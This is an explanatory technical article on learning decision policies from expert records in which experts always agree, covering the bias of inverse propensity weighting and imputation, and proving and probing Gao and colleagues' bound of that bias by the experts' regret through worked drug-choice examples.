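# Learning from experts who make the same mistake every time: how much of their error a learned policy inherits

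## Consistent decisions and the outcome nobody sees

Machine-learning researchers often train decision systems on records of what experts did. A hospital's files list each patient, the drug the doctor chose and whether the patient recovered; a social platform's logs list each post and what the moderator did with it. An algorithm can use such a record to learn a *policy*, a rule that assigns each kind of case an action or a probability for each action. An expert here is the person or system whose decisions were recorded, whether or not those decisions were right.

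When experts all make the same wrong choice on the same kind of case, the record contains no outcome for the better action because nobody tried it. A policy trained on that record can learn the same mistake. How much of the experts' error it inherits is partly a mathematical question, which requires a few definitions.

### One thousand patients

In this example, 1,000 patients have the same illness, and doctors can give each of them an older drug or a newer one. The *reward* is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not. Doctors differ over 600 of the patients, so among every kind of patient in this group, some get the older drug and some get the newer one. Doctors give the other 400 the older drug every time. This is the right choice for 360 of them, who recover and would not have recovered on the newer drug. The remaining 40 have a kidney condition, noted in their files, that makes the older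 drug useless to them, and the newer drug would have cured them all.

*Regret* is the average reward lost compared with the best available action or policy. The doctors lose 40 recoveries among these 400 patients, or 0.04 per case averaged over all 1,000. The 400 patients form the *agreement region* (S), the 40 within it form the *error region* (B), and the 0.04 is the *experts' regret* (δ). The doctors may well lose something on the other 600 too, but δ doesn't include that.

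The files show that 40 patients failed to recover, but not that anyone made a mistake, because incurable patients would have produced the same 40 zeros. An analyst who knew in advance that exactly one of the two drugs works for each patient could infer from the zeros that those patients got the wrong drug, but real records seldom come with that knowledge. *Network experiment designs for inferring causal effects under interference* states the general point, known as the fundamental problem of causal inference, that one can observe an individual's outcome with a treatment or without it, but never both.

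Analysts can normally get around this by comparing similar patients. If some people with the kidney condition had received the newer drug, the analyst could have used their recoveries to estimate how the rest would have done on it. This comparison works only if doctors sometimes treat similar patients differently. The *propensity* of an action is the probability that the experts take it on a given kind of case. *Overlap*, also called positivity, means that every action has a propensity above zero on every kind of case. Both drugs meet this condition among the 600 patients, but among the 400 the older drug has propensity 1 and the newer drug 0, so overlap fails.

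*A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) lists ethical concerns, high costs and simple oversight among the causes of missing data on a treatment. In *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023) give the examples of an airline agent who never offers twice the fare to a passenger barely affected by a delay, and of moderators who always remove certain posts, either because of ample experience or because the law requires it. When agreement comes from experience, it is some evidence that the shared choice is the better one. A legal requirement produces just as much agreement but is much weaker evidence of that.

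A doctor who always makes the same choice for a given kind of case does not destroy overlap if another doctor always makes the opposite choice. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (2010) relies on this kind of variation. Its method accepts records from a series of fixed policies, each of which may be deterministic, and does not require a record of each choice's probability. Decisions are *consistent* in the sense that removes overlap only when every expert picks the same action for the same kind of case.

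Random mistakes, unlike shared ones, tend to average out in a large record. Suppose the older drug were right for all 400 patients, but the doctors gave the newer one a tenth of the time through slips unrelated to the patient. As before, 40 people miss the drug that would have cured them and the regret is 0.04. But the files now contain 40 patients on the newer drug, none of whom recovered, and 360 on the older drug, all of whom did. A policy that learns from outcomes will drop the newer drug and do better than the doctors. Gao and colleagues include experts of roughly this kind in their simulations, each right with a fixed probability regardless of the case.

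Two common ways of using expert records run into this problem. *Imitation* trains a policy to repeat the expert's action without considering the outcome. On the 400 patients, an imitator always prescribes the older drug and inherits the full 0.04. *Deferral* uses a learned router to send each case to either the algorithm or a human. If the algorithm has learned to choose what the doctors choose, routing doesn't help the 40 patients.

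### Reweighting the record

The standard tool for judging an untested policy from old records is *inverse propensity weighting*, or IPW. It weights each recorded reward by the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action divided by the probability that the experts took it. The average of the weighted rewards estimates the policy's *value*, the average reward it would earn.

Suppose the doctors treated 100 similar patients from the group they disagree about. They gave 80 the older drug, and 40 of those recovered; they gave 20 the newer drug, and 15 of those recovered. To estimate the recovery rate if all 100 had received the newer drug, we give each record of the older drug a weight of 0/0.8 = 0 and each record of the newer drug a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. The 15 recoveries on the newer drug count five times each, so the estimate is 75/100 = 0.75, which matches the observed recovery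 rate on that drug. For a policy that tosses a coin between the drugs, the weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for the older drug and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for the newer one, and the estimate is (40 × 0.625 + 15 × 2.5)/100 = 0.625, halfway between the two recovery rates.

Besides overlap, the method requires the experts' propensities, which human experts do not record. Analysts usually estimate them from the same data, as Gao and colleagues do. The files must also contain whatever influenced both the choice of drug and the recovery. Even if these requirements are met, the method fails if the doctors instead give the older drug to all 100 patients, and 50 recover. For the policy that always prescribes the newer drug, every weight is then 0/1 = 0, so the estimate is 0 whether the newer drug would cure everyone or no one.

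### The missing term

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, put this into a formula. Write x for a kind of case, π₀(a|x) for the experts' propensity to take action a, π(a|x) for the new policy's probability of taking it, and r(x,a) for the average reward it brings. With exact propensities, the gap between what IPW estimates on average and the policy's true value is

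$$\text{bias} = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{a\,:\,\pi_0(a\mid x)=0} \pi(a\mid x)\, r(x,a)\Big].$$

The estimate is off by the expected reward of the actions that the experts never tried, each weighted by the probability π that the new policy takes it. An action that the experts do take appears in the record with probability π₀, and the estimate weights its reward by π/π₀. The π₀s cancel, leaving π times the reward, which is that action's contribution to the policy's true value. An action with propensity zero never appears in the record, so the estimate omits its contribution, and these omissions account for the whole error.

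Leaving a term out of a sum has the same effect as entering it as zero, so the method, as Sachdeva and colleagues write, "is inherently imputing reward 0". *Imputation* means filling in an unobserved reward with an assumed value. If an analyst imputes a different value, then by their second proposition the bias is the expected difference between the assumed and true rewards on the untried actions.

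Whether zero is a cautious or a reckless guess depends on how the outcomes are scored. The table below compares three ways of treating the 400 patients, first with recovery scored 1 and failure 0, then with recovery scored 0 and failure −1. Each figure is the 400 patients' contribution to the average over 1,000 cases.

| Treatment of the 400 | True value (1/0) | IPW estimate (1/0) | True value (0/−1) | IPW estimate (0/−1) |
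|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older drug for all, as the doctors do | 0.36 | 0.36 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Newer drug for the 40 only | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Newer drug for all | 0.04 | 0 | −0.36 | 0 |

Under the first scoring, IPW gives the same score to copying the doctors and to the policy that would save the 40. If the older drug had cured even one of those 40, copying would have scored higher. The second scoring uses the same patients and files, but giving the newer drug to all 400 now ties for the highest score, even though 360 patients who would otherwise recover would not.

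Sachdeva and colleagues saw the same effect in experiments. They turned a set of labelled images and a set of credit-card records into decision problems with known answers, and removed rare actions by setting every propensity below 0.01 to zero. Plain IPW learned worse policies as the share of untried actions grew. It also performed much worse when they shifted the rewards from the range 0 to 1 down to the range −1 to 0. They also tested imputing the lowest possible reward for untried actions, reasoning that whoever produced the record probably avoided an action because it was poor. When the lowest reward is 0, this procedure is identical to plain IPW. An analyst who scores outcomes from 0 to 1 and runs plain IPW is therefore assuming, perhaps without noticing, that every action the experts avoided would have earned the lowest possible reward.

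Collecting more records of the same kind does not change the table. In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) split the error of an IPW estimate into variance, which shrinks as the sample grows, and bias, which does not. They point out that in the extreme case, where the record contains only actions that the new policy would never take, the estimate and its variance are both zero. An analyst therefore cannot detect the problem from the error bars.

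The average weight indicates how often the new policy would choose actions the experts never tried. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that its expected value falls short of 1 by exactly the share of the new policy's choices that land on untried actions. For a policy that gives the newer drug to all 400 patients and follows the doctors' own mix elsewhere, the average weight is about 0.6. The rewards of the untried actions still can't be measured from the experts' data.

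Langford, Strehl and Wortman (2008), in *Exploration Scavenging*, had already shown that evaluating a policy can be impossible when whoever made the recorded decisions chose actions by looking at the details of each case, which is of course what experts do. The ways out all bring in something from outside the record:

- Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, argue that old data alone cannot in general remove the bias, and propose trying the neglected actions on new cases.
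- Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, borrow records from elsewhere, for instance from other hospitals whose doctors do use the drug. This works to the extent that patients there respond as patients here would.

Analysts can also drop the cases without overlap, but *DOLCE* (2025) notes that such remedies usually change the population under study. The 40 patients would be among those dropped.

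"Consistent" has two technical meanings in this literature, and neither refers to experts agreeing. In causal inference, *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* defines the consistency assumption as the requirement that a person's observed outcome under the treatment received equal that person's potential outcome under that treatment. In statistics, an estimator is consistent if it converges to the true value as the data grow. *Multiply robust estimation of marginal structural models in observational studies* uses both meanings, listing "outcome consistency" among the assumptions required for its estimator "to be consistent". When experts agree, IPW is generally not a consistent estimator for policies that depart from their decisions.

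### A biased estimate and a bad choice

*Value-estimate bias* is the gap, with unlimited data, between a policy's estimated and true average reward. Regret is the difference between the true average reward of the best policy and that of the policy an analyst chooses, so the bias in one policy's estimate doesn't determine the regret. In the table's first scoring, the estimate for copying the doctors is unbiased, since the estimated and true values are both 0.36, but an analyst who picks that policy gets 0.04 less reward per case than with the best one.

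The reverse also happens. In the earlier example, all 100 patients received the older drug and half recovered. The records are the same whether the newer drug would have cured 40 of them or 75, and in both cases the analyst estimates its recovery rate as 0 and rejects it. If it would have cured 40, the estimate is too low by 0.40, but rejecting the drug is still correct. If it would have cured 75, rejecting it makes the recovery rate 0.25 lower than it would have been with the newer drug.

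Sachdeva and colleagues give an example in which the bias does lead to a bad choice. Rewards run from −1 to 0. A good policy has a true value of −0.1 and a bad one −0.7, but the bad policy takes untried actions 60% of the time. If each of those actions would have earned −1, scoring them as 0 raises the bad policy's estimated value to −0.1, the same as the good policy's. The method may then return the bad policy "even with infinite amounts of training data". The bias and the loss from choosing the bad policy are both 0.6.

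Their general theorem shows that, for some assignment of rewards, choosing by IPW can lose at least the full range of the reward multiplied by the largest share of cases in which any candidate policy would take an untried action. If one candidate gives the newer drug to all 400 patients, that is 1 × 0.4, or 0.40 per case. The doctors' actual regret on those patients is a tenth of that. Without any assumption about the experts' competence, the newer drug could be right for all 400, which is why the theorem's figure is larger. Gao and colleagues rule out most of that loss by assuming that decisions the experts agree on are mostly correct, which lets them bound the estimate's bias by the experts' own regret.

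## Proof that the estimation bias is at most the experts' regret

Where the experts all took the same action, Gao and colleagues assume that the other action would have turned out badly and assign it the lower of the two possible rewards. Their Theorem 1 shows that if this assumption is wrong because the experts shared a mistake, the bias in the value estimate is at most the experts' regret. An analyst who enters "no recovery" on the newer drug for all 400 patients in the agreement region will misjudge a policy's recovery rate by at most 0.04, because the doctors' regret there is 0.04.

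The theorem is in Section 4.2 of the paper's first version, dated February 2023. Gao and colleagues posted a revision in November 2025, with three authors instead of seven and an abstract that no longer mentions consistent decisions. The theorem may be different in the revision, and everything below refers to the 2023 text.

### The imputed estimator

The theorem applies to decisions with two actions and two reward levels, such as two drugs with recovery or failure. Write $r^s$ for the lower reward and $r^o$ for the higher one. For case i, write $a_i$ for the action the experts took, $a_i^c$ for the other action, and $r_i$ for the recorded reward. From N records, the estimated value of a policy π is

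$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{x_i\in S}\big[\pi(a_i\mid x_i)\,r_i+\pi(a_i^c\mid x_i)\,r^s\big]+\sum_{x_i\notin S}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i\Big).$$

Outside the agreement region S, the estimator is plain inverse propensity weighting. Inside S, the experts' propensity for their own action is 1, so the usual weight π/π₀ is just π, and the recorded reward is weighted by the probability that the new policy repeats the experts' action. With the remaining probability, the new policy takes the untried action, and the estimator uses $r^s$ as the reward for that action.

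A policy could choose between the drugs by coin toss for each of the 400 patients. The 360 who recovered on the older drug would then contribute half a recovery each, or 180 in total. The 40 who did not recover on it contribute nothing, and neither do the outcomes the analyst filled in for the newer drug. The estimate over 1,000 cases is therefore 0.18. The true value is 0.20, because about 20 of those 40 patients would get the newer drug and recover.

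### What the proof takes for granted

The proof uses expected values, so it applies to an analyst who has unlimited data and knows the experts' propensities exactly. In the experiments, Gao and colleagues estimate the propensities with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. Errors in these estimates carry over into the policy's estimated value. In the earlier group of 100 similar patients, 20 got the newer drug and 15 of those recovered. If the analyst estimates the propensity of the newer drug as 0.25 when it is really 0.2, each recovery counts four times instead of five, and the estimated recovery rate falls from 0.75 to 0.60.

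Knowing the exact propensities also tells us which cases belong to the agreement region, which we can't determine from a short record. If a doctor gives the newer drug to one in ten patients of some kind, there is about a one-in-three chance that ten such patients in a row will all get the older one. Gao and colleagues note that small datasets can produce such gaps by chance.

The next assumption is that there are no *hidden confounders*, meaning unrecorded facts that influenced both the experts' choice and the outcome. Suppose the doctors gave the newer drug to the 20 patients who looked strongest, without recording that reason. Then the 0.75 partly reflects the patients' strength and overstates what the drug would do for the other 80. This problem arises only outside the agreement region, since inside it every patient got the same drug. Gao and Yin's later paper, *Confounding-Robust Deferral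 Policy Learning*, replaces this assumption with a marginal sensitivity model, which limits how far unrecorded facts could have shifted the odds of the experts' choice.

The theorem also depends on a condition about rewards that the paper does not list separately. The proof starts from the claim that the estimator is unbiased when the experts make no mistakes. This holds only if the untried action earns the low reward everywhere in the agreement region except where the experts were wrong. The condition allows both actions to fail on the same case but not both to succeed. The 400 patients meet it because exactly one drug works for each patient.

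The bias can exceed the regret in marketing, an application that Gao and colleagues suggest. The decision there is whether to send a customer a coupon, and the reward is whether the customer buys. A shop might always send coupons to loyal customers who would have bought anyway. It loses no purchases by doing so, so its regret measured in purchases is zero. But the estimator records "no purchase" for every loyal customer who gets no coupon, so it undervalues a policy of not sending them coupons, and its bias is greater than zero.

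Finally, the theorem is about the value of the learned policy on its own, without the router that the same paper trains alongside it.

### The proof, line by line

Take a single case x in the agreement region, where the experts always chose a and never the alternative $a^c$. The new policy's true average reward on it is

$$\pi(a\mid x)\,r(x,a)+\pi(a^c\mid x)\,r(x,a^c).$$

The imputed estimator replaces the unknown reward of the untried action with $r^s$:

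$$\pi(a\mid x)\,r(x,a)+\pi(a^c\mid x)\,r^s.$$

Subtracting the true value from the estimate removes the experts' action, because the record has its reward right. This leaves

$$\pi(a^c\mid x)\,\big[r^s-r(x,a^c)\big].$$

If the experts were right on this case, the untried action really would have earned $r^s$, and the bracket is zero. If the case lies in the error region B, the untried action would have earned $r^o$, and the bracket is $r^s-r^o$, a negative number. Cases outside the agreement region add nothing, since with exact propensities and no hidden confounders inverse propensity weighting is correct there on average. Averaging over all cases gives

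$$\text{bias}(\pi)=-(r^o-r^s)\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\pi(a^c\mid x)\,\mathbf{1}(x\in B)\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}(x\in B)$ is 1 for cases in the error region and 0 for all others. In words, the bias is minus the reward gap times the probability that a case falls in the error region and the new policy departs from the experts on it.

That probability can't exceed the probability that a case falls in the error region. The size of the bias is therefore at most $(r^o-r^s)\Pr(x\in B)$, which is what the experts lose there, δ. For the coin-tossing policy, the formula gives −1 × 0.04 × ½ = −0.02, which matches the gap between 0.18 and 0.20. A policy that copies the doctors has no bias, because it never takes an action whose reward the analyst had to guess. A policy that gives the newer drug to the 40 has the largest possible bias, −0.04, however it treats the other 360.

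Most of this was already available, since the leftover term in the proof is a special case of Sachdeva and colleagues' formula for the bias that filled-in rewards cause. Gao and colleagues add the link to the experts' competence by showing that if the analyst guesses wrong only where the experts chose wrong, the experts' losses limit the error.

The original inequality has a sign error. Gao and colleagues define δ as a negative quantity, $(r^s-r^o)$ times the probability of the error region, and then state that the bias δ′ is less than or equal to δ. For the coin-tossing policy, δ′ is −0.02 and their δ is −0.04, so the inequality is false as printed. It holds for the magnitudes, 0.02 ≤ 0.04, and it is clear from the surrounding text that they mean magnitudes. The last line of the printed proof also uses the symbol for the set of untried actions instead of the symbol for the error region.

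An analyst who doesn't know which cases are in the error region can't calculate δ, but the theorem's assumptions imply an upper bound, which the paper does not mention. Every case in the error region has the low reward, so δ is at most the reward gap times the share of all cases that lie in the agreement region and have the low reward. For the 1,000 patients, the bound is 40/1,000, or 0.04, which happens to equal δ. If 25 of the 40 had been incurable, the doctors' regret would have been 0.015, but the bound would still have been 0.04.

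### The same estimate from shifted rewards

The imputed estimator has the same expected value as plain inverse propensity weighting with the rewards shifted so that the lower one is zero. Gao and colleagues do not include this result, but it follows from their formula in a few steps.

Subtract $r^s$ from every recorded reward, apply plain weighting, and add $r^s$ back at the end. Inside the agreement region the propensity is 1, so each record contributes

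$$\pi(a_i\mid x_i)\,(r_i-r^s)+r^s=\pi(a_i\mid x_i)\,r_i+\big[1-\pi(a_i\mid x_i)\big]\,r^s.$$

With two actions, 1 − π(aᵢ|xᵢ) is the probability that the policy takes the other one, and the right-hand side is exactly what the imputed estimator uses. Outside the agreement region, a record contributes its weight times $(r_i-r^s)$, plus $r^s$. The weights there average 1 over many records, so the two $r^s$ terms cancel. In a small sample, the average may not be exactly 1, and the two methods can then differ slightly.

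When the low reward is zero, no shift is needed, so Theorem 1 also covers plain weighting of outcomes scored 1 and 0, given its assumptions. Under other scorings, it matters whether the rewards are shifted. The table uses the same 400 patients, with recovery scored 0 and failure −1. Each figure is again their contribution to the average over 1,000 cases.

| Treatment of the 400 | True value | Plain weighting | Imputed estimate | Bias of the imputed estimate |
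|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older drug for all | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.04 | 0 |
| Newer drug for the 40 only | 0 | 0 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Coin toss for each patient | −0.20 | −0.02 | −0.22 | −0.02 |
| Newer drug for all | −0.36 | 0 | −0.40 | −0.04 |

We can get the imputed figures by adding 1 to every reward, which restores the 1/0 scoring, and subtracting it again after weighting. Plain weighting of the shifted rewards gives 0.36 for copying the doctors and 0 for switching everyone to the newer drug. Subtracting 1 for each of the 400 patients, or 0.40 per case over all 1,000, gives −0.04 and −0.40. The imputed estimate therefore ranks switching everyone last instead of joint first.

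Gao and colleagues use a common scoring in their simulated data, +0.5 for a success and −0.5 for a failure. Plain weighting then enters 0 for the untried action, halfway between the two rewards, as if that action worked half the time. When they compare their estimator with plain weighting on these data, the methods' different assumptions about untried actions therefore have the same effect, on average, as adding 0.5 to every reward.

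### From a biased estimate to a chosen policy

Gao and colleagues present Theorem 1 as describing how the experts' bias carries over into the algorithm's decision policy. The theorem bounds only the error in a policy's estimated value, not the regret from acting on that estimate. Bounding the regret takes a further short argument, which they omit.

Suppose the analyst considers some set of policies, called a *policy class*, and picks the one with the highest imputed estimate. Call it $\hat\pi$, and call the policy in the class with the highest true value $\pi^*$. With unlimited data,

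$$V(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat V(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat V(\pi^*)\;\ge\;V(\pi^*)-\delta.$$

The true value of the chosen policy is at least its estimate, because the bias is never positive. Its estimate is at least that of $\pi^*$, because the analyst picked the policy with the highest estimate. By Theorem 1, the estimate of $\pi^*$ is at most δ below its true value. The true value of the chosen policy is therefore at most δ below that of the best policy in the class.

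The estimator can only underestimate a policy's value, which limits how much the analyst can lose by choosing the policy with the higher estimate. If the estimator could be off by 0.04 in either direction, a good policy might look 0.04 worse than it is and a bad one 0.04 better, so the analyst could lose up to 0.08. Hidden confounders would bring this risk back, because they can bias estimates outside the agreement region in either direction.

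On the 1,000 patients, with recovery scored 1, the highest estimate any policy can get from the 400 is 0.36. Every policy that gives the older drug to the 360 gets this estimate, whatever it gives the other 40. The true contribution of such a policy is between 0.36 and 0.40, so the analyst loses at most 0.04. Among the other 600 patients, the estimates are correct and the analyst can find the best treatment for each kind of patient. If the doctors lose a further 0.05 per case there, the learned policy can avoid that loss entirely. The bound limits the loss the policy inherits from decisions the doctors agreed on, and the policy need not inherit mistakes they disagreed about.

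With finite records, a policy's estimate can differ from its long-run average. If the difference is at most ε for every policy in the class, the loss is at most δ + 2ε, because the estimate may be up to ε too high for the chosen policy and up to ε too low for the best one. This difference can be large. A recovery rate of 0.75 based on 20 patients has a standard error of about 0.10, more than twice the doctors' regret in this example. More records reduce ε but do not change δ.

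Regret is also measured only against the policies the analyst was willing to consider. Suppose these are all rules that treat all 400 patients alike. The best of them gives everyone the older drug, so an analyst who picks it has no regret, even though the 40 patients still go without the drug that would have cured them.

A second proof of the regret bound needs much weaker assumptions about the rewards. Consider the policy that copies the experts throughout the agreement region and takes the best action everywhere else. It never takes an untried action, so its estimate is exact, and its true value is δ below the best that any policy could achieve. If the class includes this policy, the chosen policy's estimate is at least as high. If the analyst also filled in the lowest possible reward for untried actions, the chosen policy's true value is at least its estimate. The chosen policy therefore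 loses at most δ, even compared with policies outside the class.

This argument doesn't require two reward levels, and it allows cases where both actions succeed. It holds for the shop with the loyal customers, where the bias exceeds the experts' regret. There the estimator undervalues the policy of sending no coupons, but an analyst who rejects that policy loses no purchases. The argument also holds when recovery depends partly on chance. An analyst who mainly wants to choose a good policy can thus rely on weaker assumptions than one who wants an accurate estimate of its value.

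The experts' own policy never takes an untried action either, so its estimate is exact. If the class includes that policy, the policy with the highest estimate must be at least as good as the experts', apart from sampling error.

### Ties inside the error region

Neither the bound nor the imputed estimate determines how the learned policy will treat the 40 patients. Their records show the low reward for the older drug, and the analyst has filled in the low reward for the newer one, so both drugs, and any mixture of them, get the same score. The paper doesn't state this consequence either, but it follows directly from the estimator.

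It affects training in a simple way. Gao and colleagues fit their policies by gradient ascent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts a policy's parameters in whatever direction raises the estimate. For a case in the agreement region, the two probabilities sum to 1, and the direction works out as

$$(r_i-r^s)\,\nabla\pi(a_i\mid x_i),$$

where ∇π(aᵢ|xᵢ) is the change in parameters that makes the experts' action more likely. For each of the 360 patients who recovered, the factor in front is 1, and training pushes the policy towards the older drug. For each of the 40 it is 0, and their records have no effect on the policy at all.

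If the policy stores a separate probability for each kind of patient and starts each one at a half, the probability for the 40 patients stays at a half. In deployment, the paper's algorithm takes the action with the higher probability. Software often breaks an exact tie by choosing the action listed first, in which case whether the 40 patients recover would depend on the order in which a programmer listed the drugs.

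Most learned policies don't store a separate probability for each case. Gao and colleagues mostly use small neural networks, in which the same parameters serve every case, so the policy's treatment of the 40 depends on the patients who resemble them. Suppose a rule can't distinguish the 40 from 5 of the 360. The 40 add nothing to the estimate for either drug, so the estimate for these 45 patients is 5 recoveries with the older drug and none with the newer one. The rule therefore gives all 45 the older drug, and 5 recover, when the newer drug would have cured 40.

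Resemblance can also help the patients. Suppose the 40 have a raised blood marker, as do 60 of the patients over whom the doctors disagreed, and the newer drug cures those 60 while the older one doesn't. The analyst can learn this because some of the 60 received each drug. A rule based on the marker will then give the newer drug to all 100, correcting the mistake that every doctor made with the 40. Compared with giving all 100 the older drug, this raises the estimate by 0.06 and the true value by 0.10, and the difference of 0.04 is the bias from Theorem 1. But if the older drug cures the 60 instead, a rule based on the marker will give it to all 100, and the 40 will stay ill.

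Adding a penalty for departing from the experts, a common way to keep learned policies close to the record, breaks every tie in favour of copying them and guarantees the full loss of 0.04. The analyst could instead break ties in favour of the untried action. Under the theorem's assumptions, this could not make the 40 worse off, since they already have the lowest possible reward. Filling in any value strictly between the two rewards has the same effect. With 0.5 for the newer drug, the policy keeps the older drug for the 360 patients who scored 1 on it and switches the 40 who scored 0. Plain weighting does the same when successes count +0.5 and failures −0.5, and on these 400 patients it would produce the best policy.

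The approach is risky when outcomes involve chance. Suppose doctors give the older drug to 100 patients whose files look identical, and 40 of them recover for reasons nobody can identify in advance. Entering 0.5 for the newer drug would favour switching all 100, which would lose 40 recoveries if the newer drug cures nobody. Entering 0 keeps all 100 on the older drug, even if the newer one would have cured them all.

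## When the bound is reached, when it fails, and what no method can avoid

### The policy that corrects the mistakes

The bias in Theorem 1 has size δ exactly when a policy departs from the experts on every case they got wrong. The table compares three policies for the 400 patients whom the doctors all treated alike. Each policy keeps the 360 patients whom the older drug cures on that drug, and the policies differ only in how many of the 40 patients with the kidney condition they switch to the newer drug. Each figure is the 400 patients' contribution to the average over 1,000 cases.

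| Patients switched, out of the 40 | True value | Imputed estimate | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.36 | −0.02 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.04 |

The estimate is the same in every row, so it gives a policy no credit for correcting the doctors.

This can mislead an analyst choosing between two finished policies. Suppose a corrective policy switches all 40 patients but loses 0.03 per case among the 600 patients the doctors disagreed about, while a copying policy follows the doctors on the 400 and loses nothing on the 600. The corrective policy is actually better by 0.01, but its estimate is 0.03 lower, so the analyst picks the copying policy. If the corrective policy lost almost nothing on the 600, the analyst's regret from this choice would be almost 0.04. The bound of δ on the regret therefore can't be tightened either.

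In training, the bias stays slightly below δ because Gao and colleagues use networks that end in a softmax layer, which gives every action a probability strictly between 0 and 1. In deployment, their algorithm always takes the more likely action, so the policy can reach δ exactly.

### When both drugs can work

Theorem 1 can fail when both actions would succeed on the same case, as the example of the loyal customers showed. Suppose the 400 patients have identical files, the older drug cures 90% of them, and the newer drug would have cured 70%. The doctors always chose the better drug, so their regret is zero, and by the theorem the bias should be zero too. But the imputed estimate for giving all 400 the newer drug is 0, while its true recovery rate is 0.7. The bias is 0.7 per patient in the agreement region, or 0.28 per case averaged over all 1,000.

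The theorem still fails if regret is counted patient by patient. One in ten patients did not recover on the older drug, and some of them might have recovered on the newer one. That could raise the doctors' regret to at most 0.10 per patient, still far below 0.7. With recovery rates of 0.9 and 0.7, at least 60% of the patients would have recovered on either drug, but the estimator counts all of them as patients who would not have recovered on the newer one.

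A much looser bound still holds. On any case, the untried action's average reward can exceed that of the experts' action by at most the experts' regret on that case. The bias is therefore at most the experts' regret plus the amount by which their reward in the agreement region exceeded the low reward. For these patients the bound is 0 + 0.36 = 0.36 per case, while the largest actual bias is 0.28. The bound grows as the experts' results improve, so it is a poor substitute for Theorem 1.

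An analyst who can choose a drug separately for each kind of patient still makes the right choice. The imputed estimate exaggerates the older drug's advantage on these 400 patients, giving 0.9 instead of the true 0.2. But the older drug really is better, so the learned policy follows the doctors and loses nothing.

The exaggeration does matter when the policy class forces a trade-off between these patients and others. Suppose the hospital must adopt one drug for all 1,000 patients. Among the other 600, the newer drug cures 80% and the older one cures 30%. The analyst can learn these rates because the doctors used both drugs in that group.

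| Policy | True value | Imputed estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Older drug for all 1,000 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Newer drug for all 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.48 |

The analyst picks the older drug and loses 0.22 per case, even though the doctors' regret on the 400 is zero. The most an analyst could lose in this way is the bias of the best policy in the class, which is 0.28 here.

Sachdeva and colleagues analyse a remedy that would prevent this loss. They alter each candidate policy so that it takes only actions the experts sometimes took on that kind of case. "Newer drug for all 1,000" then becomes the newer drug for the 600 and the older drug for the 400. The true value of this altered policy is 0.84, and the estimate matches it because the record includes outcomes for every action the policy takes.

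With this remedy, the bound of δ on the analyst's regret holds for any policy class, even when outcomes involve chance. Altering a policy can reduce its value by at most what the experts lose in the agreement region, and all the altered policies have unbiased estimates. The value of the policy the analyst chooses is therefore at most δ below that of the best original candidate, apart from sampling error.

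The remedy requires the hospital to give up its rule of one drug for everyone. Sachdeva and colleagues also point out that the software must determine, for every new case, which actions the original decision-makers would have considered. Nobody has a formula for that when the decision-makers were doctors. In the original example, the remedy would also keep the 40 patients with the kidney condition on a drug that can't help them.

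### Propensities, hidden facts and a third drug

Errors in the propensities can cause losses unrelated to δ. In the earlier group of 100 similar patients, 40 of 80 recovered on the older drug and 15 of 20 on the newer one. If the analyst estimates the newer drug's propensity as 0.3 instead of 0.2, its estimated recovery rate falls from 0.75 to 0.50, while the older drug's rises from 0.50 to 0.57. The analyst then picks the older drug and loses 0.25 per patient in this group. The method in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* uses estimated propensities and controls the resulting bias, but any guarantee for it must account for that bias in addition to δ.

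Hidden confounders can push the choice the other way. Suppose again that the doctors gave the newer drug to the 20 strongest patients, 15 of whom would have recovered on either drug, but that the newer drug would cure only 24 of the other 80. Giving everyone the newer drug would then cure 39 patients, and giving everyone the older drug would cure 55. The analyst estimates 75 and 50, so the analyst picks the newer drug and 16 fewer patients recover.

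With three or more actions, the bound on the bias still holds if exactly one action works on each case and the experts always choose the same one. The bound can fail when experts disagree about what to do but agree on what to avoid. Suppose doctors divide some patients between two useless drugs and never try a third that would cure them all. These patients lie outside the agreement region, so they add nothing to δ, yet the estimated recovery rate on the third drug is 0 and the true rate is 1. Sachdeva and colleagues' bias formula covers this case because it sums over untried actions, whether or not the experts agreed on which action to take. A version of Theorem 1 for several actions would have to count the experts' regret in the same way.

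### Two worlds with the same records

A better estimator could avoid some of these losses, but one limit applies to every method. We can find it by comparing two possible worlds that would produce the same records.

Langford and colleagues use such a pair in their impossibility proof. In a medical version, half the patients are type 0 and half are type 1. Doctors give every type 0 patient drug 0, and none recover. They give every type 1 patient drug 1, and all recover. In one world, swapping the drugs would cure nobody, and in the other it would cure everybody. The records are the same in both worlds, so no analyst can tell whether the swapped policy is worth 0 or 1, even though each drug appears in half the records.

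In this example, however, giving everyone drug 1 is optimal in both worlds. Type 1 patients always recover on it, and type 0 patients never recover on the other drug, so switching them can't hurt. Identical records force a loss only when the experts' action works some of the time. The following derivation extends Langford and colleagues' comparison to that case.

Suppose a group of cases look alike in the files, make up a share p of all cases, and always received the same action from the experts. In one possible world, that action is better than the untried alternative by G on average, and in another, the alternative is better by g. The experts' action yields the same reward in both worlds, so the records have the same distribution. A policy learned from the records by any rule therefore takes the alternative in these cases with the same overall probability, q, in both worlds.

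If the experts are right, the rule loses pqG. If they are wrong, it loses p(1 − q)g. Now average these two losses, with weights g/(G+g) and G/(G+g):

$$\frac{g}{G+g}\,pqG+\frac{G}{G+g}\,p(1-q)g=\frac{gG}{G+g}\,p.$$

This weighted average does not depend on q. The larger of the two losses is at least their weighted average, so every rule, however many records it learns from, has a regret of at least gG/(G+g) times p in one of the worlds. A rule that takes the untried action with probability g/(G+g) has exactly this regret in both worlds.

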